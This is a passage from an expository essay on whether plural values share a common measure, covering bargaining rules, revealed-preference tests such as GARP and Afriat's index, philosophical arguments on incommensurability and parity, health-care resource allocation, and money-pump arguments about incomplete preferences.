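No score of any form fits both choices, because a score that ranks (10, 4) above (5, 7) still does so when a third option appears. Dai's objection applies most strongly to agents like this one. They can serve all their values in an orderly way, but an observer won't find a scale behind their choices.

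This rule is a simple version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution, a proposal for how two people should share the gains from a deal. Dai mentioned it together with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the option with the highest product of the two people's gains over what they would have without a deal. He was right that the weights implied by either rule change with the options. But unlike the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the Nash rule maximizes one score, like the agent that multiplied its two values, as long as what each person would have without a deal stays the same. If both would have nothing, the Nash products for the three options are 40, 35 and 28, so (10, 4) wins whether or not (2, 14) is available.

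The Nash rule picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks, so changing a fallback can change the choice. In a commenter's example, two people pool their money for one ticket in a lottery with exotic animals as prizes. A ticket with a good chance of a koala is worth 0.66 to the first buyer and 1.24 to the second, and a ticket with a good chance of a lemur is worth 0.64 and 1.86. Their fallback is to keep the money, which is worth 0.635 to the first buyer and 1 to the second. The gains from the koala ticket are 0.025 and 0.24, with a product of 0.006, and the gains from the lemur ticket are 0.005 and 0.86, with a product of 0.0043. The rule picks the koala ticket because the first buyer hardly cares whether they buy a ticket at all and so has a strong bargaining position. If keeping the money were worth only 0.6 to that buyer, the products would be about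 0.014 and 0.034, and the rule would pick the lemur ticket.

A single agent with two values has no obvious equivalent of walking away from a deal. To use either bargaining rule, it must first choose a fallback amount for each value, and this choice affects the result much as choosing weights would.

### Outcomes that no weights select

Suppose an agent can choose only (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). None of these is a Pareto improvement on another, so all three are on the frontier. But no weighted sum selects (4, 4), because with weights w₁ and w₂, (4, 4) scores 4(w₁ + w₂) and the better of the other two options scores at least 5(w₁ + w₂). On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the other two points.

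A fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) yields (5, 5) on average, which is more of both values than (4, 4). If the agent can toss coins and cares only about averages, choosing (4, 4) is a mistake, and the theorem applies again. The same criticism applies to the share rule's choice of (5, 7), because a coin toss between (10, 4) and (2, 14) averages (6, 9).

However, one toss produces ten units of one value and none of the other, never (5, 5). An agent that multiplies the two amounts would score zero either way, compared with 16 for (4, 4). The case for the coin is much stronger if the choice recurs and the amounts accumulate, because the agent can then alternate and have ten units of each value after two rounds instead of eight.

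An agent that picks (4, 4) may well have a common currency, because its choice rules out only a weighted sum. The agent would pick (4, 4) if it scored options by the product of the two amounts or by the smaller of the two.

### Strict priority

The clinic-and-library trustees treat every patient before they fund the library, so an observer has to raise the weight on patients whenever treatment becomes expensive enough. If the trustees would follow this rule at any price, no finite exchange rate fits their choices at every price.

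In a limited setting, a large enough exchange rate can produce the same choices the trustees make. The library can use only 800 hours, so if the foundation can treat only a whole number of patients, any rate above 800 hours per patient always leads to the trustees' choice.

The imitation fails if health can vary by arbitrarily small amounts and any gain in health, however tiny, outweighs any gain in learning. Then no numerical score can represent the ranking, not even a product or something more complicated. The score would need a separate stretch of the number line for each level of health, to rank different amounts of learning at that level. Each stretch would contain at least one fraction that no other stretch contains, but there are more possible levels of health than there are fractions. Trustees with this priority could therefore rank every pair of options and still have no common currency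 for the two values.

### A test for a single score

An observer usually sees only an agent's choices, not the rule behind them. Economists can test whether some single score could have produced those choices if they know the prices and the bundle the agent bought on each occasion. For an agent with several values, the price of a value is the money it takes to get one more unit of it.

If an agent bought bundle A when bundle B cost no more, economists call A "revealed preferred" to B, and they call the preference strict if B cost less. They also chain these comparisons, so if A is revealed preferred to B and B to C, A is revealed preferred to C. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids loops that include a strict preference, so if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain, the agent must never have bought B when A cost less.

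Suppose an agent buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). Each purchase costs 10, and each time the other bundle would have cost 8. The agent therefore strictly prefers each bundle to the other, which violates GARP. It could have bought the same two bundles for 16 instead of 20 by buying each at the prices where it was cheaper.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is an exact test of whether a single score can explain an agent's choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which also proposes such tests for AI models, states the theorem as an equivalence between three statements about a record in which the agent buys bundle xₜ at prices pₜ.

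1. The record satisfies GARP.
2. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ, with every λₜ positive, such that uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of occasions s and t.
3. There is a continuous score that rises with the amount of each good, has no increasing returns (it is concave), and is at least as high for each bundle the agent bought as for anything else it could afford.

In the second statement, uₜ is the score of the bundle bought on occasion t, λₜ acts as the shadow price of that occasion's budget, and pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is the extra cost of the other bundle at that occasion's prices. The other bundle's score can exceed the chosen bundle's by at most this extra cost times the shadow price. In the example, the other bundle costs 2 less on each occasion, so u₂ − u₁ must be at most −2λ₁, and u₁ − u₂ must be at most −2λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both shadow prices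 are positive.

If the agent had bought each bundle where it was cheaper, the record would have passed. Both the product v₁v₂ and the smaller of v₁ + 2v₂ and 2v₁ + v₂ would then have fitted it, but these scores give different rankings for some bundles the agent never bought. The product is 9 for (3, 3) and 8 for (1, 8), while the second score is 9 for (3, 3) and 10 for (1, 8).

Even a long record of choices doesn't fix the units of the recovered score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that this score is only ordinal, so any transformation that keeps the order of the bundles describes the choices equally well. Passing GARP therefore shows that a ranking could explain the choices, but not how much better one bundle is than another.

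Agents with very different rules can pass the test. The agent that multiplies its values passes, although its exchange rate changes. Trustees with a strict priority also pass, because their ranking has no loops. By Afriat's theorem, some score therefore fits any finite record of their purchases, even if no score fits the whole ranking. The share rule passes too when prices are constant within each budget and the fallbacks are zero. The best attainable amount of each value is then what the whole budget would buy, so the agent spends half its money on each, just as an agent that maximizes v₁v₂ would. Only choices among options of another shape, such as the three in the earlier example, show that no single score explains the share rule.

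### Measuring the violations

Because one small inconsistency is enough to fail GARP, economists usually also report how far a record is from passing. The most common measure, according to *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), is Afriat's efficiency index. It relaxes the test by choosing a number e between 0 and 1 and counting a purchase of A as a preference over B only if B cost no more than e times what the agent spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the record passes.

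In the example that violated GARP, the agent spent 10 each time and the other bundle cost 8. For any e above 0.8, 8 is less than 10e, so both strict preferences remain. At 0.8 they become ties, which GARP allows, so the index is 0.8. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) describes one minus the index, here 20%, as the fraction of each budget that a consumer may waste and still count as approximately maximizing a score.

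*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) interprets the shortfall as overspending, meaning that the consumer has a consistent score but pays more than necessary for the level they reach. The paper also mentions a psychological interpretation, in which the consumer can't tell similar bundles apart. The index is the same under both interpretations, so it can't show which is correct.

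There is no agreed pass mark either. Cherchye and colleagues report that the economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95 but admitted that his reasons were mainly sentimental, and that other researchers use 0.90 or 0.99. Andrews notes that a record can violate GARP even when its index is a perfect 1. Suppose an agent buys (2, 2) at prices (1, 1), when (3, 1) costs the same, and later buys (3, 1) at prices (2, 1) for 7, when (2, 2) costs 6. These choices violate GARP, but if e is even slightly below 1, the first purchase no longer counts as a preference for (2, 2) over (3, 1). The contradiction then disappears, so the index is 1.

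### Why passing is weak evidence

The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that budgets alone can make behaviour look orderly. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) explains his argument with a shopper who fills a basket at random. If onions become more expensive, the shopper can afford fewer of them, so a random basket contains fewer on average. A market of such shoppers therefore buys fewer onions, as economics textbooks predict, although no shopper is maximizing anything.

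In *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, Peck (2004) considers shoppers who each have income I and spend a random fraction α of it on good y and the rest on good x. If α averages a and its distribution doesn't depend on prices, then average purchases are (1 − a)I/pₓ of good x and aI/p_y of good y. A shopper who maximized x¹⁻ᵃyᵃ would buy the same amounts. In Becker's version, every point on the budget line is equally likely, so a is one half, and average purchases match those of an agent that maximizes the product of x and y.

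Individual shoppers are much less orderly than the group. In one of Peck's simulations, when the price of a good fell from 2 to 1, average purchases rose from about 23 to 43, but four of the 14 shoppers he lists bought less. So a group can look as if it has a stable common currency when none of its members does.

According to Becker, the main evidence that households behave "as if" they were rational supports equally well the claim that they behave "as if" they were irrational (quoted in Murray 2024, *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*). He meant this partly as a defence of standard economics, since its predictions about markets would hold even if its psychology were wrong. *Of Microfoundations* replies that it is strange to keep an assumption the predictions don't need. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* also finds the defence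 weak, and argues that it has had a bad influence on the design of experiments. The reply in *Of Microfoundations* seems right for a claim about what an agent values, because the budget would have produced the same averages whatever the agents valued.

Testing individuals avoids the problem of averages, but the tests can detect inconsistent choices only if the budgets cross. When one budget lies wholly inside another, every pair of choices that uses up both budgets satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, cite the concern that budgets in annual household data are often nearly nested, since incomes grow and relative prices stay fairly stable. Even when budgets cross, the test can be weak. With 10 to spend at prices (1, 2) and then at prices (2, 1), an agent violates GARP only if each choice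 falls in a particular third of its budget line, so someone who picks points uniformly at random on each line will pass eight times out of nine.

The test becomes even easier to pass as the number of goods grows. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, measure the share of all possible choices that satisfy GARP. In their two-budget example, the share is 82% with two goods and 95% with three. They prove that for any fixed number of budgets, the share that fails shrinks exponentially as goods are added, if relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying enough across goods.

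A violation requires a loop, and every loop includes a bundle that the agent could afford at another budget where prices, relative to income, were higher on average. That can happen only if the bundle contains mostly goods that were cheap at the other budget. When spending is spread at random over many goods, it is rarely concentrated enough on the cheap ones. Crawford and Tian compare this to tossing coins, where a long series rarely comes up nearly all heads.

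With realistic numbers of goods and budgets, even random choices usually pass GARP. In simulations with prices based on grocery data from Denver, more than 90% of random choices from ten budgets passed once there were nine goods. With 50 budgets, 95% passed once there were 20 goods. An agent with dozens of values and a short record would therefore almost always pass, even if it chose at random. Researchers can make the test stricter by assuming that the agent scores certain groups of goods separately. With 24 goods and ten budgets, splitting the goods into six groups of four cut the share of random choices that passed from almost 100% to at most 7%. But a failure might then mean only that the researchers had chosen the wrong groups.

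Well-designed experiments detect inconsistency better, because researchers can make the budgets cross near the bundles people are likely to choose. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared an experiment with ordinary shopping. The researchers gave 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China 22 decisions about how to divide tokens between two accounts, one of which would be picked at random to pay out. They also had records of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases over two years. The average efficiency index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but customers who were more consistent in one setting were no more likely to be consistent in the other.

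Despite the similar averages, the experiment and the supermarket also differed on a stricter test, which Chen and colleagues took from Cherchye and colleagues. The test keeps a person's budgets but shuffles the proportions in which they bought the goods. If the real record scores no better than most of the shuffled ones, it can't be told apart from random choice. At the usual 5% significance level, 77% of the customers passed in the experiment, but only 23% did in the supermarket. Shoppers who failed may still have been choosing consistently. Someone who buys meat and vegetables in nearly the same proportions every month may be maximizing a score perfectly, but shuffling those proportions changes so little that the test would almost never detect it.

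## Whether a forced choice shows that values share a measure

Economists often infer how much people value something from what they give up for it. In a study by Erik Nord, medical professionals and other well-informed people said how much total health benefit they would sacrifice to give priority to the sickest patients. Boot reports that their answers implied a weight for each value, and that the relative weights differed between people by a factor of 70. An economist could conclude that each person had an exchange rate between helping the sickest and producing the most health, and that people disagreed about what the rate should be.

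A pluralist can reply that these people had to give an answer, and could have done so without comparing the two values. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays describes a judge who must award first prize in a piano competition to Anastice or Beatrice. If the two are incomparable in musical talent, the judge still has to name a winner, and might choose based on who made more effort or whose win would please the sponsor, Anastice's uncle. The award then shows how the pianists compare in effort or in pleasing the sponsor, but not in talent. A stable rate over many decisions would be better evidence of a comparison, though a fixed points system could also produce a stable rate.

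A justified choice may show more about the options than an arbitrary one. Chang thinks every justified choice depends on a comparison of the options, so for her it shows that they are comparable in whatever respect matters to the choice, though not that they share a unit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen thinks a choice can be justified as long as no other option is better, so a choice between two incomparable options can be justified too.

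So the economist's inference has a gap, but this doesn't prove that any options lack an exchange rate. To argue that some do, pluralists usually rely on the small-improvement argument.

### Two careers and a pay rise

In Chang's version of Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist, the clarinettist's salary rises by $10. The argument has five steps.

1. Neither career is better than the other.
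2. The musical career with the extra $10 is better than the musical career without it.
3. The musical career with the extra $10 is still not better than the legal career.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the extra $10 would make the musical career better than the legal one.
5. The original careers are therefore not equally good, although neither is better.

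If one scale measured both careers, they would tie at one music salary at most, and any higher salary would make music the better career. According to the argument, the careers don't behave this way.

The philosopher Donald Regan objects to the first step. He thinks one career may well be better, or the two may be exactly equal, but people can't tell which because the careers are so different. Chang answers with a hiring committee that has to compare a metaphysician with a moral philosopher. The members read all the candidates' work, consult experts and deliberate at length, then conclude that neither candidate is more talented. She thinks this gives them positive evidence for the first step, whereas Regan would have to attribute their conclusion to ignorance. But even careful experts can miss a small difference.

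Boot's "large improvement" argument is harder to explain in that way. In his example of scarce treatment, helping the 500 sickest patients gains 500 QALYs and helping the 500 with the milder disease gains 1,000. He thinks neither policy is better, and that neither would be better even if the second gained 2,000. If the policies had been nearly tied, doubling the benefit of one should have made it better. Someone who thinks 2,000 QALYs clearly outweigh priority for the sickest will reject this example, and Regan could say that people don't know which policy is better over a very wide range of benefits. If Regan is right, a tighter budget makes research into the options more valuable, because mistakes do more harm, but it doesn't change the exchange rate between the values that people are trying to find.

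Suppose instead that the first three steps are true, or at least that ignorance doesn't explain why people accept them. In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz describe three competing explanations of such cases.

Raz concludes that the careers are incomparable. A person can use reason to rule out the bad options, but then simply chooses among the rest. On this view, a student who can afford only one kind of training must choose earlier than one who can try both, but choosing law doesn't show that law was better or that music was worth a certain salary. Poverty can also change the options. If the clarinettist could no longer pay the rent, music might be clearly worse than law. The student could then rank the careers, but would have learned nothing about how the original two compared.

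**Parity.** Chang thinks the argument leaves out a fourth way options can compare, besides being better, worse or equally good. She calls it being "on a par". To show that very different things can be comparable, she imagines a terrible painter, Talentlessi, who is clearly less creative than Mozart. A series of painters, each very slightly more creative than the last, leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. If Mozart is comparable with one of them, Chang argues, such a small improvement can't make him incomparable with the next, so he must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Since neither is more creative and they don't seem equally creative, she concludes that they are on a par.

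Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". The argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, so that even a single grain would have to count as a heap. The comparison with Talentlessi is convincing, but given this objection, it only weakly supports a comparison with Michelangelo.

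Even if Chang is right, parity doesn't provide a common currency. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang rejects the view that units of value can always measure the difference between ranked items. *Parity, interval value, and choice* adds that giving each item a range of values, instead of a single number, can't represent parity either.

A tighter budget could still affect how someone ranks options that are on a par. Chang distinguishes between reasons that come from the facts and reasons that people create by committing to something. A student who has to choose between law and music may commit to law, which gives them a reason to turn down later offers in music. An observer could then find a consistent preference for law, but the student would have created that preference by choosing. The preference also wouldn't show how much better law was for them.

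The philosopher John Broome thinks the comparison between the careers is vague, so it is neither true nor false that one of them is better. *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability* (Herlitz, 2025) illustrates this with three bald men. Alan and Bob have lost hair in a similar pattern, and Alan is definitely balder. Charles has lost his in a very different pattern, so there may be no definite answer to whether he is balder than either of them. More information about their hair wouldn't help, because the word "balder" isn't precise enough.

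Broome imagines a line of legal careers, from much worse to much better than a fixed musical career. Several in the middle are neither clearly better nor clearly worse. He argues that these are cases of vagueness, relying on a "collapsing principle": if it is false that law is better than music, but not false that music is better than law, then music is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to this principle. Other defenders of the vagueness view argue that it is simpler, since philosophers already accept that evaluative words can be vague and may not need a further relation such as parity. That argument seems better, although it doesn't show that every hard choice is a case of vagueness.

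Of the three explanations, vagueness comes closest to allowing a common currency, because each way of making "better" precise could have its own exchange rate. Suppose the trustees of the clinic and the library think that treating a patient is definitely worth more than one library hour and definitely less than five, with nothing definite in between. Treating a patient costs as much as two library hours, so neither use of the money is definitely better. Cutting their budget from $80,000 to $70,000 doesn't settle which to fund, because the relative cost stays the same. If the price of treatment tripled, treating a patient would cost as much as six library hours, and the library would definitely be the better use. A smaller budget may give the trustees a practical reason to adopt a precise rate, but it doesn't determine which rate between one and five they should choose.

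### Friendship and money

Raz has another argument, which doesn't depend on small improvements. Chang (2001) introduces it in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* with a billionaire who offers her $1 million to end her friendship with Eve. According to Raz, anyone capable of friendship would refuse and be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. He thinks these reactions express a belief that friendship and money are incomparable, and that holding this belief is part of being a friend.

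Chang reconstructs Raz's reasoning as a process of elimination. Someone who thought the friendship was worth the same as the money, or less, could hardly show high regard for it by refusing the money. Someone who thought it was worth more should be willing to buy a friendship for less than it is worth, such as Eve's for $99.99. Since friends aren't willing to do that either, they must believe that friendship and money can't be compared. Raz thinks that people who put money above friends are incapable of having friends, but not that they are mistaken.

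Raz accepts that people give up friendships for money indirectly. Many move away from friends for a better-paid job, and nobody is indignant at the suggestion that they would. Many people would also refuse any amount of cash to let someone die, but would spend only a limited amount to save a sailor trapped in a sunken submarine. An economist could infer a price from the job or the rescue. Raz would reply that someone who takes the job is balancing work against companionship, whereas someone who takes cash to drop a friend shows disrespect. On his view, a person could consistently move away for an extra $20,000 a year and refuse the billionaire's $1 million, so neither choice would reveal a general price for friendship.

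Chang replies that people do compare friendship with money, and rank friendship higher. Judging that Eve's friendship is worth more than a dollar, which buys two packs of bubble gum, surely doesn't make someone a bad friend. Chang also imagines a person who has never considered whether friendship and money are comparable. If someone now asks them, their answer can't show that all their past friendships weren't real. Even if friends did have to believe that friendship and money are incomparable, the belief could still be false.

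The indignation also supports Chang's ranking. People feel that comparing friendship with money demeans friendship but not money. This difference would be hard to explain if the two were incomparable, because neither would then be above the other. Chang concludes that friendship is "emphatically" better. In an experiment by Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people tended to choose things like friendship over money, and found such choices easier than others. The researchers suggest that participants followed a rule rather than calculating a trade-off. This fits Chang's claim about ranking, but does not support the idea that people have an exchange rate between friendship and money.

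Both philosophers use "money" to mean the ordinary things it buys, such as a new car or a cruise. If the $1 million would pay for an operation to save her mother, Chang would be choosing between a friendship and a life. This limits what Raz's argument can show about shared budgets. In a health service, money spent on one patient could have paid for another patient's care, so a manager who refuses to put a price on a life is still choosing between patients.

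### The wrong that remains

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that even the best available choice can involve serious wrongdoing. She separates the question of which option to take from the question of whether any option is free of serious wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis answers only the first. If every option wrongs someone, the person who chooses may owe them an apology or compensation, and should ask whether the conflict could have been avoided.

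In one of her examples, poor parents in India kept their children out of school because they needed the children's earnings. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a midday meal that helped make up for the lost income. An exchange rate between education and income might have helped parents choose, but it would not have led anyone to this solution. A shadow price is more useful because it shows how much a larger budget would achieve. But it doesn't show whether anyone has been wronged, or whether a different arrangement would remove the conflict more cheaply.

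A wrong that remains after a choice is not evidence that values lack a common measure. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother can save one of her two children from death only by choosing which. The same value, a child's life, is at stake on both sides, yet saving one child can't make up for losing the other. For this reason, the philosopher James Griffin distinguishes irreplaceable loss from incomparability. Richardson replies that parents love what is particular about each child, which no single scale can represent. Nussbaum's practical advice holds whether Griffin or Richardson is right.

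A strong argument on the other side is that health services should use consistent rates because waste harms patients. Wouterse, van Baal and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of Health in a Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, state the usual principle that the limit on what a service pays for health should reflect what the money would otherwise achieve. *Prioritising time for communication in healthcare* adds a principle of equality, reporting that most ethicists want the same priorities to apply at every level of a health service and to every type of care, so that similar cases get similar treatment. So when hospital departments save fewer lives than they could because they use different rates, the patients who lose out have a legitimate complaint.

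Some doctors accept this reasoning even when it counts against their own patients. In *Rationing cancer treatment*, a Norwegian interview study, an oncologist said it would be selfish to insist on a treatment that cost two million kroner for each year of life. Others pointed out that traffic safety and kindergartens also needed money.

This argument shows that a service should apply one rate consistently, at least for the same kinds of benefit. It doesn't show which rate is right, or that the values have a true rate. It is also compatible with Nussbaum's view, because a service can use the same rate for everyone, admit that it has wronged the patients it turns away, and look for ways to avoid the choice.

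### Health planning on a fixed budget

Herlitz applies the small-improvement argument to health care. If no health benefit has absolute priority over another, there must be some number of headaches for which neither curing them all nor saving a life is better. He doubts that adding a dollar would then make curing the headaches better. He calls such benefits "incommensurable in value", but he uses the phrase for any pair in which one benefit can't be determined to be better than, worse than or as good as the other, whether because of incomparability, parity or vagueness.

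Herlitz argues that QALYs must misrepresent some pairs of benefits because they rank every pair. He compares three medical technologies, assumed here to cost the same.

| Technology | Gain in quality of life | Extra years of life | Total in QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.6 | 10 | 11.6 |
| Q | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Q− | 4 | 7 | 11 |

A planner who maximizes QALYs must choose Q. One who keeps the two benefits separate may choose P or Q, but not Q−, because Q provides one more year of life than Q− at the same quality. Under a fixed budget, this planner can therefore avoid waste within each decision without an exchange rate between length and quality of life. The planner could also accept any medicine that meets either of two standards. Herlitz's example is a rule to fund a medicine if $30,000 buys either one extra year of life or a gain in quality of life worth 1.5 on the same scale.

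Choices that are each permissible can still add up to a bad result, which Herlitz calls "value leakage". Suppose two regional offices of a health service each choose between a programme for back pain and one for depression, and neither office can say which is better. The programmes are the same in both regions, except that the back pain programme costs $10 less in the second. The first office funds back pain and the second funds depression. If they had swapped, the service would have had the same two programmes for $10 less. Over a thousand such pairs of decisions, the service would lose $10,000 that could have paid for other care.

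Herlitz describes this as a failure of coordination. A planner who saw both decisions together would reject the wasteful pair without deciding whether back pain matters more than depression. But a large health service can't easily make all its decisions together, and a shared ranking lets its offices coordinate without consulting one another.

Herlitz therefore considers a second approach, in which the service adopts a complete ranking that preserves every comparison already settled, such as that paraplegia is worse than a headache. This prevents the leakage. If the ranking places the depression programme above the more expensive back-pain programme, the first office can't fund back pain. If it places depression equal to or below the more expensive back-pain programme, the cheaper back-pain programme must rank above depression, so the second office can't fund depression. The service would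 then use a single scale in its calculations, although Herlitz holds that no such scale measures the benefits themselves.

He is not satisfied with this solution either, because many complete rankings would preserve the settled comparisons and the values give no reason to prefer one of them. He also objects that the ranking gives planners a reason to favour one group of patients over another where they had none before. This second objection seems less serious if the service presents its ranking as a rule for avoiding waste, not as a discovery about what health is worth. Patients could still fairly ask why it chose this ranking when another would have avoided waste just as well.

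In *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources*, Herlitz (2023) offers a possible answer in which planners first discard the options that the relevant values rule out, then choose among the rest based on the community's commitments. For instance, a region that had publicly committed to improving mental health could fund the depression programme for that reason.

Two-step procedures can cause problems when the options change, as Herlitz himself argued in earlier work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose plan X is better than plan Y, neither can be ranked against plan Z, and the tie-breaking rule puts Y above Z and Z above X. When all three are available, the first step eliminates Y because X is better, and the tie-breaker then selects Z over X. If X is withdrawn, the tie-breaker selects Y over Z. The patients who would have benefited from Z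 lose their funding because a plan that the service wasn't going to fund was withdrawn. Further conditions on the second step might prevent this, but planners can't use just any tie-breaker that seems fair.

Leaving options unranked also gives officials more discretion. Herlitz warns that when several options are permissible, prejudice may influence which patients get treatment. A tighter budget can increase this risk, because officials must reject more programmes they could have justified funding. A published rate would leave them less room to favour one group, even if the service could have justified a different rate.

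## Whether repeated choices punish gaps in preference

Herlitz's two regional offices wasted money because neither could rank the two programmes and nobody coordinated their decisions. A single agent that makes many decisions might waste money in the same way. An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor treats both as equally good. Each such pair is a gap. If gaps always led to waste, an agent short of resources would have a reason to fill them. A common currency requires a complete ranking, although a complete ranking is not enough, as the case of strict priority showed.

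Arguments that faulty preferences lead to waste usually involve a money pump, a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes an academic who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 a year. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to this offer, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate professorship. A corrupt dean charges him $20 for each switch, so after three switches he has his original offer and $60 less. Because his preferences form a cycle, the dean can repeat the same trades.

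A gap is not a cycle, and it is less clear that it costs anything.

### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth describes an agent that likes mushroom pizza and pepperoni pizza more than plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. Between mushroom and pepperoni, it keeps whichever it has. It isn't indifferent, because an indifferent agent would swap back and forth if swapping were free.

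A committee of two would behave this way if one member cared only about mushrooms, the other cared only about pepperoni, and either could veto a trade that left them worse off. Wentworth points out that any agent whose preferences have no cycles can be represented by such a committee. Each option is a point in a space with one dimension per member, and the agent prefers one option to another only if no member ranks it lower. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members needed to represent them. It is two for the pizzas, and it is always finite when there are finitely many options.

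This result concerns how an agent's preferences can be described. Wentworth goes further when he suggests that human behaviour approximates the choices of such a committee, and bets that a full brain scan would reveal several optimizers negotiating with each other. The mathematics doesn't support this conjecture, since an agent without any parts could have the same preferences.

The model also covers agents whose preferences depend on their history. Wentworth's example is a financial market, where traders accept only trades that do not leave them worse off. What the market as a whole will buy depends on which traders have become rich, even at the same prices. He states without proof that a market therefore has no single utility function in general, although it is the standard example of a system that nobody can exploit.

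Wentworth left choice under uncertainty as an open problem, but he conjectured that any agent that avoids waste under uncertainty acts like a committee of expected-utility maximizers. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, had already proved something similar. He dropped the requirement of complete preferences from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and showed that a set of expected utilities represents any preferences that satisfy the remaining axioms. Nau's theorem does not settle the conjecture, because it assumes those remaining axioms, while Wentworth hoped to derive the committee from the avoidance of waste alone.

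### Losses accepted and gains refused

The committee never takes a sure loss, because every trade it accepts leaves each member at least as well off as before, and so no series of trades can leave any member worse off. This requires no foresight, and no memory beyond knowing what it currently holds.

However, it can miss a sure gain. Suppose both members also like money, and the agent has a mushroom pizza. Someone offers to swap it for a pepperoni pizza, and will then offer to swap that for a mushroom pizza plus $1. Accepting both trades would leave the agent with the same pizza and an extra dollar, but the mushroom lover vetoes the first trade. Knowing about both offers in advance doesn't help, because the mushroom lover can predict that the pepperoni lover will veto the trade back.

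An agent with a single score can also miss the dollar. If it values mushroom 50 cents more than pepperoni and doesn't know the second offer is coming, it will refuse the first. Knowing about the second offer would be enough for this agent to get the dollar, but the committee's members would also need some way to bind each other.

Other agents with gaps will pick either option when they have no preference, so they risk a loss. Suppose such an agent has a mushroom pizza and $1. It swaps both for a pepperoni pizza, then swaps that for a mushroom pizza without the dollar. Neither swap went against its preferences, but it has lost $1. Gustafsson calls this kind of money pump "non-forcing", since the agent could have stopped at any point without acting against its preferences. He notes that exploiting such agents would be an unreliable way to make money, because the agent might keep the pepperoni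 pizza.

### Agreeing to drop the vetoes

Wentworth later argued, with David Lorell, that gaps in preference do make agents follow plans when better ones are available. They argued that the members of a committee should agree in advance to drop their vetoes on some trades, as long as each member gains overall. The agent they form would then act as if it had filled its gaps. Wentworth thinks an agent without separate members would commit itself to the same behaviour, but he wrote when discussing this step that he had "never worked through the math".

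The members could gain by dropping their vetoes. For example, a coin toss might decide which pizza the agent starts with. On heads, it starts with mushroom and can swap it for pepperoni plus $1. On tails, it starts with pepperoni and can swap it for mushroom plus $1. With both vetoes in place, the agent has an even chance of each pizza. Without them, it has the same chances and always gets an extra $1.

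Suppose each member's favourite pizza is worth $10 to them and the other is worth nothing. Before the toss, the average values are as follows, with the mushroom lover's first.

| | Pepperoni lover keeps veto | Pepperoni lover drops veto |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom lover keeps veto | 5, 5 | 10.5, 0.5 |
| Mushroom lover drops veto | 0.5, 10.5 | 6, 6 |

The members face a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better if both drop their vetoes than if both keep them, but each does better by keeping their own, whatever the other does. They can escape the dilemma if they can make binding promises or will face the same choice many times with no known end. They might also escape it if they reason so similarly that each can expect the other to choose the same way. Otherwise, they will probably keep their vetoes and lose the dollar.

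The weighted-sum theorem would apply if the two members cared only about averages and reached agreements covering every kind of offer, until no further agreement could benefit them both. The agent would then act as if it had a fixed exchange rate between the two members' satisfaction. That rate would depend on how they bargained and which offers they expected.

An agent that is willing to pick either option across a gap can get the dollar without any such agreement. Before the toss, it can see that always swapping gives it the same chance of each pizza as never swapping, plus $1. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that in cases like this an agent must prefer the gamble that gives it the same chances of better outcomes. A rival principle doesn't require this preference, since however the coin lands, the agent doesn't prefer the pizza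 it could swap for to the one it has. If Francis and Gustafsson are right, the agent should always swap. It can do so and still have no preference between mushroom and pepperoni, so the dollar gives it a reason to adopt a policy but not to fill the gap.

Gaps also create a difficulty under uncertainty, unrelated to waste. Suppose a third pizza is worth $4 to each member. A coin toss between mushroom and pepperoni is worth $5 to each on average, so the committee prefers the toss to the third pizza. Yet it prefers neither mushroom nor pepperoni to the third pizza, because a different member would veto each swap. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) calls the rule against preferring a gamble in this way, without preferring any of its possible results, Negative Dominance. The paper proves that, for incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of options, the rule conflicts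 with a standard axiom called Independence, under which mixing an equal chance of some third outcome into two gambles doesn't change which one is preferred. Anyone who defends gaps has to give up one of these two attractive rules.

### Remembering what was turned down

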